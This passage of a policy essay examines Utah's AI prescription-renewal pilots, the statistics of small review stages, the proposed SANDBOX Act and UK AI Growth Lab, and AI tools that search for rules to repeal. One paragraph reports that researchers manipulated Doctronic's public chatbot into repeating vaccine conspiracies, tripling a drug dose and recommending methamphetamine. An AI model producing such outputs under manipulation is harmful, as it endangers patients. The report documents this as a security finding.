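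The memorandum's other proposals are better. It proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring patients on the clot-preventing drugs to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. These requirements would make explicit a protection that the old rule provided as a side effect. The changes respond to concerns that members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised in public comments. The trial's own measurements had not alerted the state to the hazardous drugs.

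### What 100 or 500 cases can detect

In October 2026 Utah approved a bolder pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Utah added two other pilots at the same time, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

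The early stages are more likely to reveal a mistake if mistakes are common. The table gives the chance that a reviewer finds at least one wrong prescription among the cases reviewed, assuming the reviewer recognises every mistake. The columns for 100 and 500 correspond to Nolla's stages, and those for 250 and 1,250 to Doctronic's.

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | 100 cases | 250 cases | 500 cases | 1,250 cases |
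|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% |

A test of 100 cases is enough to expose a system that is plainly bad, and 500 will almost certainly expose one that is wrong once in 100 cases. Rarer mistakes will probably go undetected. By the 3/n bound, 500 cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate as high as 0.6%, which would mean 300 wrong prescriptions if the service grew to 50,000 patients. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it wouldn't be for blood thinners.

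Reviewers also miss mistakes. If a doctor who approves one sensible prescription after another catches only half of the errors, reviewing 500 cases is about as informative as having a perfect reviewer check 250.

The mix of cases also matters. Doctronic's first 250 patients, spread over 190 drugs, would average little more than one patient per drug. Most would be on common drugs, so flecainide might not have come up. Nonalgorithmic describes the 250-patient count as applying to each group of medicines, which would be a real improvement on the signed text, but the cardiovascular group alone contains dozens of drugs.

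A stage that ends after a set number of patients can also end too soon. Acne treatments usually take two or three months to work. If Nolla signs up 100 patients in a fortnight, it will leave the first stage before anyone knows whether those patients got better or had to stop because of irritation. The doctors will have judged only whether each prescription looked reasonable. Setting a minimum period for each stage, as well as a minimum number of patients, would be a simple fix.

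Checking a sample of renewals later also does almost nothing for the individual patient. If doctors check 5% of renewals, about 20 bad ones go out for each bad one they see. That is still enough to detect a general decline, such as drift or the effect of a bad update.

### Results and security findings

Results from Doctronic's first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company cites 97%. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable blog post, explains that this figure counts cases where at least one of two physicians agreed, even if the other would have refused the renewal. When the AI sent a case to a doctor instead, the doctors thought it was right to do so 69% of the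 time and too cautious in the rest, which is a better error for a new system than too little caution.

Later figures are less favorable. Nonalgorithmic cites data that the Utah radio station KUER published in October, covering 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. For 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. If the AI completed those 13, more than 2% of its completed renewals were doubtful, or over 2,000 per 100,000.

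These disagreements are the closest available measure of how often the physician's check catches a problem, which an agency would need to know before dropping the check permanently. But the early reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and nobody has run the same test on ordinary renewals. Utah could mix 500 AI renewals with 500 from ordinary clinics and have doctors review them without knowing which are which. If the doctors objected to 2% of both groups, the check was adding little, but if they objected to 2% of the AI renewals and only 0.2% of the clinics', it was catching problems. The state has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the data, and Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that the October expansion would also involve outside evaluators.

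Security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into repeating vaccine conspiracy theories, tripling a pain medicine's dose and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They said that flaws remained after they had told the company. Axios noted that Utah's renewal system has safeguards that the public chatbot lacks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an outside security test also found potential weaknesses, but hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits.

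The hard stops are probably the best protection in the design, but they don't stop a patient who lies about symptoms to get an allowed drug. The early stages are unlikely to reveal this problem, however many patients they include, because few of the first patients will be trying to deceive the system.

Accountability has also suffered. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, the JAMA Internal Medicine article, published at the end of August, still reported a cap and compulsory arbitration. The agreement itself preserves patients' legal remedies, and the company carries malpractice insurance.

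### The SANDBOX Act and the AI Growth Lab

Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would create a federal version. As introduced in September 2025, the bill would let the White House science office waive a federal regulation for two years and renew the waiver four times, for a total of up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to respond, and if it didn't, it would be treated as having no objection. Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

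Supporters argue that developers shouldn't have to wait for Congress to rewrite old rules, and that waivers would give Congress evidence about which rules to change. Cruz also says that companies in the programme would still have to follow other laws. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

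The best argument for the bill is that it would produce evidence, but it is poorly designed to do so. Incident reports would leave out most missed diagnoses and wrong refusals, because companies rarely hear of them. Ten years is also long enough for the people who ran the old check to retire. A better bill would require a measurement before the waiver starts and a new decision, with published results, at each renewal. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

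Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab looks more careful on paper. Companies would get a licence to test a product while the government relaxed particular rules. Breaching the licence would stop the test and could lead to a fine. The government suggested that some protections, such as safety and fundamental rights, should not be relaxed. It asked whether to run one central lab or let each regulator run its own. Each regulator knows better what its own rules prevent, but a central lab suits products that fall under several regulators. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, replied that lawyers need clarity about existing rules more than exemptions from them. The lab was still a proposal when the consultation closed in January 2026, and the government would need new powers from Parliament to relax statutory rules.

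### Programs that search for rules to cut

Agencies now use AI to help find rules to loosen. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that DOGE had built a tool to review about 200,000 federal rules and mark those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected about half to be removed. Staff at the housing department used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had misread the law in several places. DOGE published no error rate. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

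New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a "regulatory reset" in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI-Assisted Regulatory Overhaul to Cut Red Tape* (2026). State agencies are to review their regulations, fees, fines and boards, with AI helping to find rules to simplify. The state says the aim is to improve government, not shrink it. That is more promising, but no error rate for its AI has been published either.

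DOGE's tool compares the text of a regulation with the statute behind it. It may be good at finding rules whose statute is no longer in force, but whether a statute requires a rule has little to do with whether the rule protects anyone. Congress never told the SEC to make brokers apply automatic limits to orders. The SEC wrote the market access rule under its general powers, so a tool that checked only whether a statute requires each rule could list that one for removal.

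Incidental protection is even harder to find because it usually isn't in the text of the rule. Utah's licensing law requires a licensed person to authorise a prescription renewal, but it doesn't mention that this person may notice when a patient's kidneys have weakened since the last prescription. Finding such cases would require clinic notes, pharmacists' queries and reports of harm. AI could be very useful here because it can read thousands of these files and link them to the rules that produced them.

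An agency could also test its search tool before relying on it. It could include 50 rules with a documented protective effect among those the tool searches, hide their names, and count how many the tool recommends cutting. Even if a tool wrongly flagged only 1% of 200,000 rules, that would be 2,000 mistakes.

### Bringing a rule back

A federal agency that regrets repealing a rule normally has to go through the whole rulemaking process again to restore it and, under the ten-for-one order, name ten other documents for repeal. With a waiver, the old rule returns automatically unless someone extends the waiver. An agency can get the same effect by suspending a rule for a fixed period or by writing the condition for its return into the repeal.

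The condition for restoring a rule needs a specific number. Suppose a state lets software renew a group of drugs without a physician, and independent doctors judged 2% of renewals to be wrong before the change. Each quarter the doctors check 400 random renewals, and the old rule returns if they find 16 or more wrong. If the error rate hasn't changed, they should find about eight, and would find 16 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. If the error rate has doubled, they would find 16 or more in about half of quarters, so the rule would probably return within six months. A lower threshold would detect a rise in errors sooner but cause more false alarms.

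The means of enforcing the rule also have to remain in place. If the only laboratory that tested a product has closed, restoring the testing requirement won't protect anyone for a year or two.

### The record a reviewer should leave

Whoever removes a rule should leave a public record so that a successor can find a mistake and undo it. One page is enough. The right-hand column shows an invented entry for Utah's physician check on blood thinners.

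| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact text, its legal basis, the date and the official who decided | A licensed prescriber must authorise each renewal; suspended for one company for 12 months |
| Each failure the rule might stop, and at which step | Weakened kidneys make the dose too high; the prescriber sees the blood test at renewal |
| The substitute control, and who runs it | The company's questions about bleeding; the pharmacist's check |
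| A measurement from before the change | Share of ordinary renewals in which the prescriber changes or stops the drug |
| Who watches which indicator, and for how long | Independent doctors check 400 random renewals a quarter for two years; the state counts hospital admissions for bleeding |
| The threshold, and how the rule returns | 16 wrong renewals in a quarter end the waiver |
| Where the evidence is | Decision logs, past versions of the software and the drug list |

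Agencies are most likely to skip the entry for the measurement from before the change, which nobody can reconstruct later. The entry on substitute controls matters most when several agencies are cutting rules at once. If the records are searchable, an official who wants to loosen the pharmacists' rules can look up every earlier removal that relied on a pharmacist's check and find that Utah's blood thinner patients depend on that check.
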